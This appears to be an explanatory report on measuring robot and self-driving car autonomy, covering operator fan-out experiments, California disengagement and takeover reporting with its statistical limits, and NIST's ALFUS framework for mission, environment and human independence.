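Results should stop improving once a team has more robots than its fan-out, and an experiment can check this. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) reports such a test, with 12 participants and teams of 2, 4, 6 and 8 simulated robots. Each participant completed six eight-minute sessions. The robots had to fetch up to 22 objects from an unfamiliar maze, and the operator chose their destinations and could redraw their routes. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something in a camera image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost, meaning those still in the maze when the session ended.

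The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight brought back only about three more objects than teams of two, although they reached objects deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots than teams of two and four. Crandall and Cummings put the observed fan-out between four and six, and note that the best team size depends on the relative value of objects and robots. If a robot is worth far more than an object, the smaller teams look better.

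Measured neglect time varied greatly with team size, although the robots ran the same software. Operators with two robots had time to spare and tended to micromanage, which cut neglect periods short. Operators with eight sent them on longer trips and left them alone until they arrived. Average interaction time differed by only 2.3 seconds between the smallest and largest teams. An assessor who tested these robots in pairs would therefore have rated them much less autonomous than one who tested them in groups of eight. Olsen and Goodrich had anticipated part of this, since they found that users who don't trust a robot step in sooner.

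The changing neglect time also made predictions of fan-out less reliable. Crandall and Cummings tried four published methods, each with data from one team size.

| Method | Prediction of fan-out |
|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rose with the size of the measured team; about 4 from teams of eight |
| Olsen and Goodrich's formula | Rose almost in line with team size; within 4 to 6 only from teams of six and eight |
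| The same formula with waiting time added | Fairly consistent, but too low |
| Performance with and without attention | 3 from teams of two, four and eight; 5 from teams of six |

None was consistently right. The original formula worked only when the measured team was already about as large as the answer, so it is least useful to a buyer who has tested one or two robots and wants to know whether to order ten.

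Crandall and Cummings then built a simulation that also modelled how operators chose which robot to help next and how long they took to choose. They used data from one team size to forecast the objects collected and robots lost for the other team sizes, averaging 10,000 simulated results for each forecast. The forecasts followed the observed trend but were slightly pessimistic. They were less accurate the more the two team sizes differed, especially when the data came from teams of two. The robots always had their exact locations, which real robots often lack, and Crandall and Cummings say their results don't carry over to teams of real robots.

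### Why fan-out overstates the number

With a fan-out of 4, each vehicle takes a quarter of the operator's time, so four vehicles take all of it, and the arrangement works only if no two need help at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles), cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. To stay below that level, the tunnel operator can supervise at most 0.7 × 4, or 2.8 vehicles, which in practice means two.

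Irregular timing makes vehicles wait. If the 60 and 20 seconds are averages and the actual times vary randomly, following exponential distributions, a standard queueing calculation for four vehicles shows that a stopped vehicle waits an average of about 21 seconds for the operator. On average, only 2.4 of the four vehicles are moving. If the times were fixed and the vehicles stopped one after another at even intervals, none would wait and three would always be moving.

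Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time ($WT$) to the formula:

$$\text{Fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IE + WT} + 1$$

They write "interaction time" where Olsen and Goodrich write "effort". With no waiting, their formula is the same as the original. With a wait of 21 seconds, the tunnel vehicle's fan-out drops from 4 to about 2.5. Waiting includes the time a vehicle spends queued behind others and the time lost before the operator notices that it needs help. The formula counts queueing as extra interaction time, even though the operator spends that time on another vehicle, whose interaction time is already counted. It is therefore better read as a penalty for delay than as a breakdown of how the operator spends time, which may partly explain why its predictions were too low in Crandall and Cummings's study.

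Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated aircraft on a bombing mission and faced either 7 or 13 unexpected changes of plan in half an hour. Lost awareness was the largest source of delay, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in queues and 82 seconds for the interactions themselves. Including waiting time in the calculation reduced the predicted number of aircraft per operator by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software that supported the operator.

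The 36 per cent drop came from the most automated version, level 6 on the ten-point scale of automation, in which aircraft armed and fired on their own unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods in the schedule and recommended changes. Operators focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they overlooked aircraft in trouble, and waits grew longer. However, only three people used each version, and nobody flew a larger or smaller group, so the lower capacities were calculated with the formula rather than observed.

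Switching between robots also takes time. Olsen and Goodrich think understanding a robot's situation after a switch is probably the main limit on fan-out, regardless of what the robots can do. They also expect choosing the next robot to take longer as the team grows, so interaction effort is not the constant that the formula implies. Current displays can make switching harder. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality interface for drone fleets, describes pilots having to piece the situation together from separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, and mentally rotate each view to match the drone's heading.

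Software can choose which robot the operator should help next, but the operator still needs time to understand that robot's situation. According to the review *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), the Fleet-DAgger method sends human help to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks, but assumes that supervisors can switch between robots immediately. Fong and colleagues suggest dividing response time into the time a request takes to arrive and the times the operator takes to notice it, to understand the problem and plan, and to act. A tester could then see whether a slow response came from the link, the display or the difficulty of the problem.

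### Recent fleets and their operators

Recent experiments show the same strain with more vehicles. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways for remote operators to help automated vehicles through road works, with one to four requests at a time. As the number rose, operators missed more requests and took longer to attend to the rest. Results varied most between operators when there were four requests, so an average fan-out could be too high for many of them.

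Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, found that workload can also depend on what the operator was doing a moment earlier. In two studies with 34 participants in total, people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, reported the colour of one that vanished and rated their workload. After a small reduction in the swarm, ratings tended to stay higher than for people who had been watching the smaller number all along. After a small increase, they tended to be the same or lower. The pattern disappeared with larger changes, but sudden large increases reduced accuracy. The effects were modest, and spotting a missing drone is only a small part of supervision, but no version of the fan-out formula includes the operator's recent workload. Hunt and colleagues also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical because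 the limit varies so much with task and interface.

Robots that learn from human corrections can produce much higher estimates of how many robots one person can supervise. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed one robot on four tasks and, without running ten together, calculated the load on an operator supervising ten. On the least demanding task, the robot needed 21 seconds of intervention in 2,472 seconds of work, so ten would occupy the operator 8.5 per cent of the time. On the most demanding task, the figure was 30.8 per cent. Simple division gives more than a hundred robots per operator on the first task and about 32 on the second. The paper doesn't make that claim, and warns that its averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long robots might wait.

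*HELP* (2026) describes two people supervising twelve learning robots. One sits at a virtual-reality station and takes over robots remotely when an alert arrives. The other walks the floor, resets the robots, watches them continuously and flags those that need help. The ratio is six robots per person, but neither person could do the job alone. Counting only takeover time would leave out most of the floor operator's work.

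The robotaxi company Waymo has one of the largest disclosed ratios of vehicles to remote operators. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The agents answer requests for information, and the car's software can use or reject their advice, so a request is not the same as a disengagement. Waymo had not disclosed how often agents have to help, and the ratio is a poor measure of attention demand without that figure. An agent could easily look after 43 vehicles if each needed a minute of help a day, but not if each needed two minutes an hour, because that would add up to 86 minutes of work every hour.

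Staffing for the average also fails when many vehicles need help for the same reason. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo cars stood still at intersections. Waymo later said that a spike in requests had overwhelmed its remote assistance (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*, 2026). If even 300 cars had asked for help at once, with each of the 70 agents helping one car, 230 would have had to wait.

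## Counting interventions: self-driving cars and learned robot control

Interventions are easier to record than attention. When a safety driver in a self-driving car takes the wheel, the car's log records the time, the place and the change of control, so nobody has to guess what the driver was thinking. California created the best-known public record of such events. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements every year. In April 2026 it replaced that requirement with several narrower reports.

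### What companies had to report

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, the old rule defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, the rule covered deactivations required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. A driver did not have to report switching the system off at the end of a shift.

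Companies filled in one row per event. The form, the California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), asked for the date, the car, the type of road, the cause and who had initiated the disengagement: the car's own system, a test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. Companies also had to state how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. Dividing one total by the other gives the figure that newspapers and campaigners usually quote:

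$$\text{Miles per disengagement} = \frac{\text{miles in autonomous mode}}{\text{number of disengagements}}$$

The reports covered only part of each company's driving, leaving out private roads, other states, simulation and all commercial service under a deployment permit, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which released the last full year of data. Leaving out commercial service made a big difference for Waymo. The Assembly's paper puts Waymo's driving between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 at 61.5 million miles, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Waymo's disengagement figures for 2025 cover about 3.3 million miles.

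The DMV also said that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. Gyagenda and Roth say the DMV devised the disengagement rate because broad levels of driving automation couldn't distinguish one car from another. If so, the DMV expected much less from its data by 2026.

### The 2025 figures and the role of chance

People compared the companies anyway. The table shows three companies' results for the year to November 2025, from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group that opposes Uber's plans for robotaxis with Nuro's technology, but it took the numbers from DMV data. The last column adds a 95 per cent confidence interval for each company's long-run average, calculated from its count and assuming that disengagements happened independently and at a constant rate.

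| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

The three companies' 4.7 million miles were probably driven with a test driver aboard. All permit holders together drove a little over 9 million test miles, of which 4.2 million were driverless, so roughly 5 million had a driver, close to the three companies' total.

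The ranges don't overlap, so chance alone doesn't explain the gaps between companies. Zoox's average is three times Waymo's, but the two may have driven on different roads and given their drivers different instructions, so the averages aren't a direct comparison of their software. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which is also too big a change to be luck. Worse software, harder routes or a new vehicle could have caused it.

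Chance matters much more for small test programmes. Suppose a company drives $N$ miles without a single disengagement. Its true rate could still be well above zero. If events are independent and happen at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of seeing none in $N$ miles is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

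Driving 30,000 miles without a disengagement therefore rules out only rates above one per 10,000 miles. To show that a car has fewer than one disengagement per 60,000 miles, a company would need 180,000 miles without any. A software update during those miles would weaken the result, because a different system would have driven the later miles.

A single good month can mislead. The Robot Report, a trade publication, reported that Waymo averaged 5,596 miles per disengagement in 2017, and that its best month was November, with one disengagement in about 30,500 miles. November's figure was more than five times the average, but it could easily have been luck. At the year's average rate, a month with that mileage would have one disengagement or none about 2.8 per cent of the time, and a year of twelve such months would have about a 29 per cent chance of including at least one result that good.

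### Easy miles and hard miles

Gyagenda and Roth's objections would apply even with unlimited data. They point out that the rate doesn't reflect how complex the environment is, how well the car drives or how much of the time its automated system is available. A company can also improve its rate by choosing easy conditions, which they give as an example of Goodhart's law.

Differences in routes can reverse a ranking. Suppose car A has a disengagement every 1,000 miles in city centres and every 50,000 miles on freeways, while car B goes twice as far between disengagements in both places. Each drives 100,000 miles. A does 10 per cent of its miles in the city and has 11.8 disengagements on average, or one per 8,475 miles. B does 90 per cent in the city and has 45.1, or one per 2,217 miles, which is almost four times A's rate.

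This can happen without any company cheating. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Tesla recently extended the hours of its robotaxis in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said they couldn't run later because the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. The precaution is sensible, but it also keeps the darkest hours out of any count of the cars' interventions or crashes.

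One type of setting can matter more than the average of all the others. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, and the DMV has since barred its driverless cars from California's freeways. A long test on freeways without roadworks would have produced an excellent intervention rate and missed the problem.

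The number of disengagements is also a poor measure of driving quality. A car that brakes hard for shadows may never need its test driver to take over, but the car behind may hit it. The Assembly's paper cites an analysis in which 58 per cent of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. It also describes a federal investigation into hard braking by cars from the robotaxi company Cruise.

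Each company also decided for itself what counted as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report's account of the 2023 data, and some takeovers looked unnecessary once the company had simulated what the car would have done. Discounting such takeovers can be reasonable, since a cautious driver will often step in when the car would have coped, but the company that builds the simulator also benefits from a low count. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, which covered earlier data, warned that one company might report an event while another left out a nearly identical one, and that engineers sometimes disengage on purpose to check their systems.

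A company could also improve its rate by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, but this would make the tests more dangerous.

### Following one system over time

Interventions do have advantages as a measure. Recording them costs almost nothing when a driver is already in the car, and outsiders can understand them. They also happen far more often than serious crashes, which are too rare to show a team whether last week's update helped. By the $3/N$ rule, showing that a car kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without a death. Consumer Watchdog quotes a similar estimate of hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, from the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

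Suppose the team sends the same car round the same city loop, at the same hours and with the same instructions to its drivers, for 10,000 miles each before and after the update. It records 20 interventions before the update and 8 after it. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 4 per cent of the time. After 20,000 miles, the team has decent evidence of progress on that loop, and it doesn't need to know how the loop compares with anyone else's.

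The causes of disengagements can be more useful than the total. Of Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017, 19 followed an unwanted manoeuvre, 16 a perception problem, 13 a hardware problem and 9 a software problem, and one involved a reckless road user. An engineer can use that list to decide what to fix first. Researchers use the reports too. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analyses them to help define the crash problem of cars with automated driving systems.

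Cruise's record shows how far a trend in disengagement rates can be trusted. According to The Robot Report, Cruise said it averaged one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles in 2020, and one per more than 60,000 miles in the second half of that year. In August 2023, after Cruise won approval to expand its commercial service, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections. That October, one dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver's car had knocked her into its path. These events don't prove the 2020 figures wrong, because the software changed in the three years between. But when a test driver takes control of a frozen car within seconds, the takeover counts the same as any other disengagement, and miles per disengagement can't show what would have happened with nobody in the seat.

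### California's rules since April 2026

The California DMV's new rules replace the single count with separate counts. *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a DMV memo to the industry, sets 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. Reporting duties depend on the type of permit.

| Report | Tests with a driver | Driverless tests | Commercial deployment |
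|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Takeovers after system failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, where a person must be ready to take over |
| Immobilisations | None | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The closest successor to a disengagement is a takeover after a system failure. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which contains the new testing rules, requires companies to report every case in which a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. A company can no longer leave out a takeover because the car would have been fine in simulation. Each report gives the time, the coordinates and a cause. An analyst can still divide miles by takeovers and can use the coordinates to compare takeovers on similar roads, although the mileage reports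 give only totals.

Two companies could still classify the same event differently, because deciding what counts as a "malfunction" takes some judgement. The term includes degraded performance, but a driver who takes over out of caution, before anything has clearly gone wrong, may or may not have responded to a malfunction.

The braking reports address part of the objection about driving quality. They cover any braking in autonomous mode that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Each report must also name the object the system identified as the reason for braking, or state "no recognized object", which would reveal a car that brakes for shadows, at least on faster roads.

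### When there is no driver to take over

The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports 552,895 driverless test miles in California in the year to November 2024. The total rose to about 4.2 million the following year. When nobody is in the driver's seat, most help comes from people elsewhere, and whether that help counts as an intervention depends on what they do.

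The new rules distinguish remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate the car in real time, from remote assistants, who give it information, advice or a revised goal but don't drive it. The Assembly's paper defines an immobilisation as a stop in an active travel lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Suppose a car stops because a fallen branch blocks its lane and it can't find a way round. If a remote driver steers it past the branch, the company has to report an immobilisation. If a remote assistant suggests a path and the car follows it, the stop falls outside that definition, even though the car failed to cope with the same obstacle. The old disengagement count would normally have left out the second case too, because the automated system stayed on.

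The immobilisation report lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way to clear a stopped car, even though the definition seems to exclude such cases. Companies may interpret the rules differently until the DMV clarifies them.

The blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how much the count depends on the definition. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the Assembly's paper. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Commercial cars were exempt from disengagement reporting, so the official count would have excluded any such stops in commercial service. The paper also reports that the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot. If most of them did so without a person driving them, most of the 1,593 stops might not count as immobilisations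 under the new rules either.

Waymo has disclosed how many remote agents it has, but without a figure for how often they help, that number doesn't show how much help its cars need. California now requires companies that test driverless cars to describe what triggers a request for assistance, how fast assistants respond and how many must be available. But none of the regular reports covers assistance that succeeds and lets the car drive on. A company could therefore move work from remote drivers to remote assistants and report fewer immobilisations, even if its cars needed just as much human judgement.

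### Robots with learned control

Counting interventions works for other robots too, usually with hours in place of miles. Many recent robots run on a learned control policy, which is software that turns camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Engineers train it on examples or through practice instead of writing every rule by hand. They can't easily predict where such a policy will fail, so an obvious measure is how often people have to rescue the robot.

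The intervention rate depends heavily on the task. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), the least demanding task needed 21 seconds of intervention in about 41 minutes, or 31 seconds per hour. The most demanding task needed about 111 seconds per hour, so a buyer who saw only the first figure would underestimate the help that task needs by a factor of more than three.

The share of time also doesn't show how often someone had to step in. In 41 minutes, 21 seconds of intervention could be one rescue or seven 3-second rescues, about one every 6 minutes. Seven rescues are much worse for an operator who has to stop other work and understand the robot's situation each time. Time between interventions shows this difference but doesn't distinguish a 3-second nudge from a 10-minute repair, so a buyer needs both figures.

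Runs of this length can't support strong claims about reliability. Even if the robot had needed no help in 41 minutes, the $3/N$ rule would allow an average rate as high as one intervention every 14 minutes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot averages at least an eight-hour shift between interventions, a team would have to run it for 24 hours without an intervention.

Manual resets and learning from corrections make intervention counts harder to interpret in robot learning. A log of takeovers leaves out manual resets, such as the floor operator's in *HELP* (2026). When a robot learns from corrections, an operator may step in early to give it a useful example, even if it might have recovered on its own, so the intervention rate partly reflects how the operator chose to teach. The rate also averages over a policy that changed during the run. To find out how much help the finished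 robot needs, a team has to stop training and measure again.

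## The ALFUS framework: mission, environment and human independence

Unlike measures of commands, attention or interventions, ALFUS also rates the mission and the environment. It should therefore distinguish a vehicle that needs no help in a clean pipe from one that needs no help in a collapsed tunnel.

### From one scale to three axes

The ALFUS working group first met at NIST on 18 July 2003. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) reports that people from more than 20 government organisations presented their views. Several agencies already had their own autonomy scales. The Army Science Board, which advises the US Army, had one that ran from a remote-controlled toy at level 0 to an "autonomous conglomerate" at level 10. According to NIST's *Meeting Report for the First Federal Agencies Ad Hoc Working Group Meeting* (2003), participants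 discussed several such models but agreed on none.

The Army's Future Combat Systems programme needed definitions of autonomy for the next version of its requirements document that autumn, so six members took on drafting terms and a model before the second meeting in September.

The group also disagreed about whether to number the levels. Some participants preferred named modes, because numbered levels suggest equal steps in capability. Others argued that soldiers relate better to numbers, and the group settled on a simple scale up to 10. *Autonomy Measures for Robots* (Huang, Messina and colleagues, 2004) explains why one format can't serve everyone. A general deciding whether to deploy scout vehicles may want only a value from 1 to 10, while test engineers need to know which environments and missions the vehicles have to handle. ALFUS therefore has detailed metrics for each axis and a simpler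 set of levels to summarise them.

By December 2007 the group had held 17 workshops and narrowed the term "level of autonomy", which had originally covered all three axes, to mean only independence from people. It renamed the three-axis description "contextual autonomous capability". This describes a system by the missions it can perform, the environments in which it can perform them, and how independently of people it can do so.

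The group also renamed two of the axes. Human independence was first called "human-robot interaction", but more interaction means less autonomy, so that axis ran in the opposite direction from the others. Environmental complexity was first called "environmental difficulty", which the group came to think was too subjective.

In January 2008 the work moved to a committee of SAE International, a standards organisation for vehicle engineers. The vocabulary is still available as SAE's *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2019). SAE gave it "stabilized" status in June 2025, which means SAE no longer reviews it regularly.

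### Why independence from people isn't enough

Huang and colleagues define autonomy as a system's own "integrated" ability to sense, interpret what it senses, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act in pursuit of its "assigned" goals. They call these seven abilities the root autonomous capabilities. The word "integrated" matters because separate functions may not be enough. For example, a tunnel vehicle might recognise cracks and plan routes, but be unable to plan a route that gives it a better view of a crack.

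*Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Messina and Albus) lists an early proposal that autonomy is "having free will", which would have excluded any machine that only pursues goals set by others. Under the definition the group adopted, goals are "assigned", so people can choose a machine's goal without making it less autonomous. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (Huang, 2008) adds that the goal can come from another system, such as a computer that plans missions for a fleet. The group left open whether learning and building a model of the world should be added to the list of root capabilities.

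The definition concerns the machine's own abilities, so a machine that needs no human is not necessarily highly autonomous. The group's example is a washing machine, which needs no human interaction during a wash cycle. It would score very well on the measures in the previous sections, since ten seconds of button-pressing followed by a 90-minute cycle would give it a fan-out of 541. But it does a narrow job in a sealed drum, while a scout vehicle has to cross unfamiliar ground and react to what it finds there. Huang, in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, a set of background slides, describes the contrast as "human-less operation vs. human-like performance".

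In 2003 the participants agreed that washing machines should not count as having high levels of autonomy. Under the later definitions, however, level of autonomy refers only to human independence, so a washing machine can have a high level of autonomy and a low contextual autonomous capability. Huang and colleagues similarly note that an ant and a fully autonomous robot might have the same level of autonomy, although their missions and surroundings are completely different. Quoting only the ALFUS level of autonomy therefore leaves out the mission and environment, which the group added two axes to describe.

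### Mission complexity

The metrics for mission complexity cover tasking, collaboration, planning and situation awareness. Tasking starts with task decomposition, which divides a mission into smaller and smaller tasks that an assessor can rate one by one. "Inspect the tunnel" might divide into 100-metre stretches, each stretch into tasks such as "drive to the next crack" and "photograph it", and each task into movements of the tracks and the camera. The metric counts the levels and the subtasks. A large military mission could have nine levels, from an army division down to a single actuator, a part such as a motor that produces movement. A simpler version has only three levels: group tasks, vehicle tasks and skills.

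These counts mean little unless different engineers divide a mission in the same way. ALFUS borrows some rules from 4D/RCS, a NIST design for robot control systems. The subtasks must together complete the larger task, each task should have a clear start and finish, and the divisions should resemble the ones people use in practice. Another guideline is that a controller's cycle should nominally last ten times as long as the cycles of the controllers one level below. If the tunnel vehicle adjusts its motors every hundredth of a second, a controller five levels higher would have a cycle of 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. An engineer who follows this guideline can't add levels at will to make a mission look more complex.

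The number of subtasks is much less constrained. One engineer might count "photograph the crack" as one subtask, while another might divide it into moving the camera, switching on a lamp, focusing and taking the picture. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the same task may divide differently for robots with different capabilities. The count then partly reflects the robot's design, although it is supposed to describe the mission.

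Size is an unreliable guide to a mission's complexity. A mission with several teams tends to be complex, but finding a particular person in a large city with one vehicle is also complex. The tasking metrics therefore also include the types of knowledge a task requires, the precision it needs in time and space, its risks, and how quickly its goals change. Others cover the number of decisions the machine faces, how those decisions depend on one another, and how many tasks run at once.

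The lowest rating for collaboration means there is none, and the next covers cooperation between a machine's own subsystems. The medium and high ratings both include cooperation at the level of the whole mission, but the high rating also requires an understanding of the mission's intent. That would be hard to test, because two vehicles can share a map and divide up a tunnel without either representing why the city wants the inspection. Data sharing is easier to record, by counting the channels and noting the types of data and how often the machines exchange them.

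The planning metrics include the share of a mission that a machine can perform without a prewritten plan, and how its own plans compare with an operator's. Situation awareness has a spatial scale, which runs from the machine's internal state to the strategic picture, and a time scale. On the time scale, the tunnel vehicle might detect water on the floor, recognize that it is rising, or predict that the exit will flood in twenty minutes.

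Many of the planning and awareness metrics describe the robot more than the mission. For example, a city can't state in a contract how well a vehicle's plans compare with an operator's before it knows which vehicle it will buy. It can only state what work in the tunnel will require, such as a new plan about every ten minutes because of blocked passages.

The reason for this mixture is that ALFUS describes a system partly by the missions it can perform, so the hardest mission a vehicle can handle is information about the vehicle. But a buyer who wants to match robots to jobs needs separate ratings of what the job demands and what the robot can do. If the robot's ability already influences the job's rating, comparing the two is partly circular.

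### Human independence

The human independence axis includes several measures from earlier sections and adds others. The table shows the two ends of each scale.

| Metric | Least independent | Most independent |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention time | Near 100 per cent of mission time | Near 0 per cent |
| Planning by people | People prepare the whole plan | The machine prepares the whole plan |
| Level of interaction | The operator controls individual motors | The operator only assigns the mission |
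| Workload | High | Low |
| Robot initiative | People decide what the machine communicates | The machine finds the right people and negotiates with them |

The ratio of intervention time to mission time has the same strengths and weaknesses as the other measures of operator time. Huang and colleagues suggest that neglect tolerance might be used instead when people and machines share the initiative.

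The planning metric has two conflicting definitions. It is named as the ratio of human planning time to mission time, but described as the portion of the plan that a person generates beforehand. Suppose an operator spends 6 minutes drawing the complete route for a 60-minute inspection. The time ratio is 10 per cent, but the person's share of the plan is 100 per cent. Of two assessors following the same document, one could conclude that the vehicle is nearly independent and the other that it isn't independent at all.

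The level of interaction has seven steps: the operator may assign a mission, set strategic goals, set tactical goals, assign tasks, choose a route, use something like an autopilot, or control individual motors. This scale partly addresses the problem that commands vary in importance. It places a vehicle that is given a route and one that is steered continuously on different steps, however many messages or bits their operators send. But it has no rule for vehicles controlled at more than one level. Most operators of the tunnel vehicle would assign a mission and then occasionally take over the steering, so the vehicle belongs on two steps.

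The robot initiative metric gives a robot credit for contacting people, which the bandwidth measure counts against it. On the ALFUS scale, a robot that asks for approval ranks above one that only presents options, and a robot that contacts the correct individual on its own ranks higher still. The tunnel vehicle would therefore rate well for initiative if it reported a dangerous crack directly to the structural engineer. But answering that report takes the engineer's time, so the same message could also worsen the vehicle's rating for intervention time. The net effect depends on how an assessor weights the two metrics.

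Workload is the least settled of the five. The group proposed a scale of low, medium and high but didn't define the boundaries between them. Huang and colleagues wonder whether workload could be judged from the number of screens, the mouse clicks a task requires, or how long operators can look away from the display. They warn that workload ratings can be highly subjective and depend on the operator's training and physical condition. Huang's slides add the operator's skill level and the ratio of operators to machines. One example in the slides specifies an intervention frequency of 20 per cent, six months of training and one operator per machine. It makes sense to specify training, because a supplier could otherwise lower its intervention figures by using its best operators in the test.

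Participants in the 2003 meeting suggested that this axis should not treat human and robot involvement as fractions that add up to one, because a well-designed interaction at a high level might greatly increase what the whole system can do. Suppose an engineer tells the vehicle that one wall was rebuilt last year and needs only a quick look. The vehicle had no way of knowing about the repair, so the advice improves the inspection without taking over anything the vehicle could have done alone, but a ratio of human time to mission time still counts the advice as dependence.

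### Environmental complexity and the solution ratio

To rate environments, the group first tried to list every attribute that could matter, such as terrain, climate and traffic. Huang and colleagues worry that such ratings depend too much on the particular machine, and propose a more general measure, the solution ratio:

$$\text{Solution ratio} = \frac{\text{choices the robot can make}}{\text{choices that meet the objective}}$$

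A robot in the middle of a wide, flat field can move in any direction for some time without going wrong. All its choices are correct, so the ratio is 1, the lowest possible complexity. If no choice is correct, as in a dead end with no room to turn or reverse, the formula divides by zero and Huang and colleagues call the environment infinitely complex. A robot that can't move has no choices, which gives 0/0, which they leave undefined.

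Most real places lie in between. Suppose the tunnel vehicle enters a chamber and can head in any of 36 directions, ten degrees apart. If 9 of them lead onward and the other 27 end at a wall, the ratio is 36/9, or 4.

An assessor has to decide how finely to count the choices. This hardly matters for a wide exit. With 360 directions, one degree apart, about 90 would lead onward and the ratio would still be about 4. The choice can change the result greatly for a narrow exit. If the only way out is an opening five degrees wide, counting in one-degree steps gives a ratio of 360/5, or 72. Counting in ten-degree steps gives 36 if one of the directions lines up with the opening, and infinity if none does.

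The size of the area raises a similar problem. The proposal is to calculate a ratio for each space of a fixed size and accumulate the results over the whole mission, but the guidelines for choosing that size were still "to be developed". If accumulating means adding, an open field cut into 100 squares, each with a ratio of 1, scores 100. A maze of 10 squares, each with a ratio of 4, scores 40, so the field is rated more complex. If accumulating means multiplying, the field scores 1 however many squares it has, but the maze scores more than a million. Under either rule, one square without a correct choice makes the mission's score infinite.

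The ratio also leaves out how hard it is to carry out the correct choice. A train on a railway has only one way to go, the correct one, and so may a robot in a tunnel through rubble. Both ratios are 1, the same as for the open field, although the robot needs far better perception and control than the train. Huang and colleagues use this example and add grades of difficulty to account for the difference. The table applies these grades to a vehicle 50 centimetres wide.

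| Difficulty | Meaning | Example for the tunnel vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond physical capability | The machine can't get through | A gap 45 centimetres wide |
| Highly restrictive | Minimal clearance, such as 5 per cent | A gap 52.5 centimetres wide |
| Restrictive | Enough clearance, but the machine needs advanced perception and planning | A winding path through rubble |
| Low restrictive | Enough clearance, and basic perception is sufficient | A straight, empty passage |
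| Unrestrictive | Open and fully traversable | A large, empty hall |

The grades separate the railway from the rubble, but they also make measured complexity depend on the machine again, which the solution ratio was supposed to avoid. The 52.5-centimetre gap is no longer highly restrictive for a vehicle 40 centimetres wide, because it leaves 31 per cent clearance. The boundary between "restrictive" and "low restrictive" depends on what an assessor regards as advanced perception, which has changed a good deal since 2007. There is also no rule for combining a grade with a ratio, so an assessor can't tell whether a restrictive path with a ratio of 1 is more or less complex than an easy junction with a ratio of 4.

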